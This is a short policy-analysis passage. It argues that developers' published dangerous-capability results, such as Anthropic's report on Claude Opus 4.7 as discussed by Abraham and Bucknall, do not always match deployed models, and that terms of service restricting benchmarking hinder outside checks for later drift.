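Developers publish dangerous-capability results for named releases, but these don't always describe the model that people use. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 gives some of these scores as the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a reasonable way to estimate the worst case, but it gives outsiders no exact baseline for measuring later drift. Six of the nine companies' terms of service also restrict benchmarking or could discourage it, which makes it harder for anyone else to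 repeat the tests over time. Developers may test each update privately, but outsiders can't see the results.
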